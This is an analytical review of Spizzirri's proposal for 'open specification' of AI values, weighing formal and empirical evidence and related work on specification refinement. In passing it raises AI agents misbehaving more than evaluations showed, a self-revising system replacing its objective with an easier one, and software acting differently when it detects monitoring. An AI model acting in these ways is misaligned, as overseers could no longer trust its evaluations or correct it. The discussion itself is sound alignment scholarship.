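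In this account, a system falls into the trap when neither its objective nor the concepts it uses to interpret that objective can change in response to its own operation. Retraining more often doesn't solve the problem, because the system still optimises a fixed target between updates. Spizzirri calls for "open specification", in which a system forms and revises its values through constant interaction with people. Fixed specifications are still adequate for tools that have a limited job and are monitored from outside, which presumably includes the office robot.

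Research on learned rewards supports part of this, since reward models go wrong less when people keep supplying new comparisons during training. That is evidence for frequent updates, which Spizzirri considers insufficient, but not for the more radical alternative.

Berlin's point doesn't clearly favour open specifications either. An open system also has to act when liberty and equality conflict, and Spizzirri concedes that it would, like people, live with the conflict without resolving it. If two options have no common measure, choosing either may not be a mistake, so a fixed rule that picks one isn't necessarily misaligned.

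It is also unclear what would count as open. A program that revises its own concepts does so by some procedure, and if that procedure is fixed, the program still seems to have a fixed specification, only at a higher level. Spizzirri raises this objection to specifying a method of moral reasoning instead of a list of values, and it applies to open specification too. The paper acknowledges that the rules for monitoring an open system could also become fixed.

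Spizzirri cites the work on temporal logic as formal support, because tiny changes in an environment's probabilities can reverse the best policy for a task without a time limit. But that result concerns unknown probabilities, not words whose meanings change, and it does not hold when the task has a deadline. The empirical support is also indirect. In a 2025 study Spizzirri cites, language models misbehaved more as agents than ordinary evaluations had suggested, but flawed training tasks could explain that as well as a fixed objective could.

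Some specifications already change during training, in a limited way. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar et al., 2026) presents software that makes a coarse logical specification more detailed so that an agent can learn harder tasks. Ambadkar and colleagues proved that any run that satisfies the new version also satisfies the original. This guarantee prevents the new version from allowing anything the designer ruled out. It also prevents the software from correcting a specification that wrongly forbids something, so an open specification would have to give up the guarantee.

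A system that can revise its objective may replace it with one that is easier to satisfy. Spizzirri accepts that the system's values could drift or be manipulated, but expects these dangers to be manageable because people can watch the values develop, as they do with children. The comparison is weak because software may change much faster than a child and may behave differently when it detects that someone is watching.

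Spizzirri offers a test, predicting that no closed system will stay aligned as it becomes more capable and autonomous and meets new situations. The prediction is hard to refute, since no finite number of trials could show that a system will behave well in every new situation. Spizzirri thinks the strongest objection is that "open specification" is a placeholder for a solution, and plans five more papers in reply. In the last, Spizzirri plans to test the idea on groups of agents that learn by interacting.
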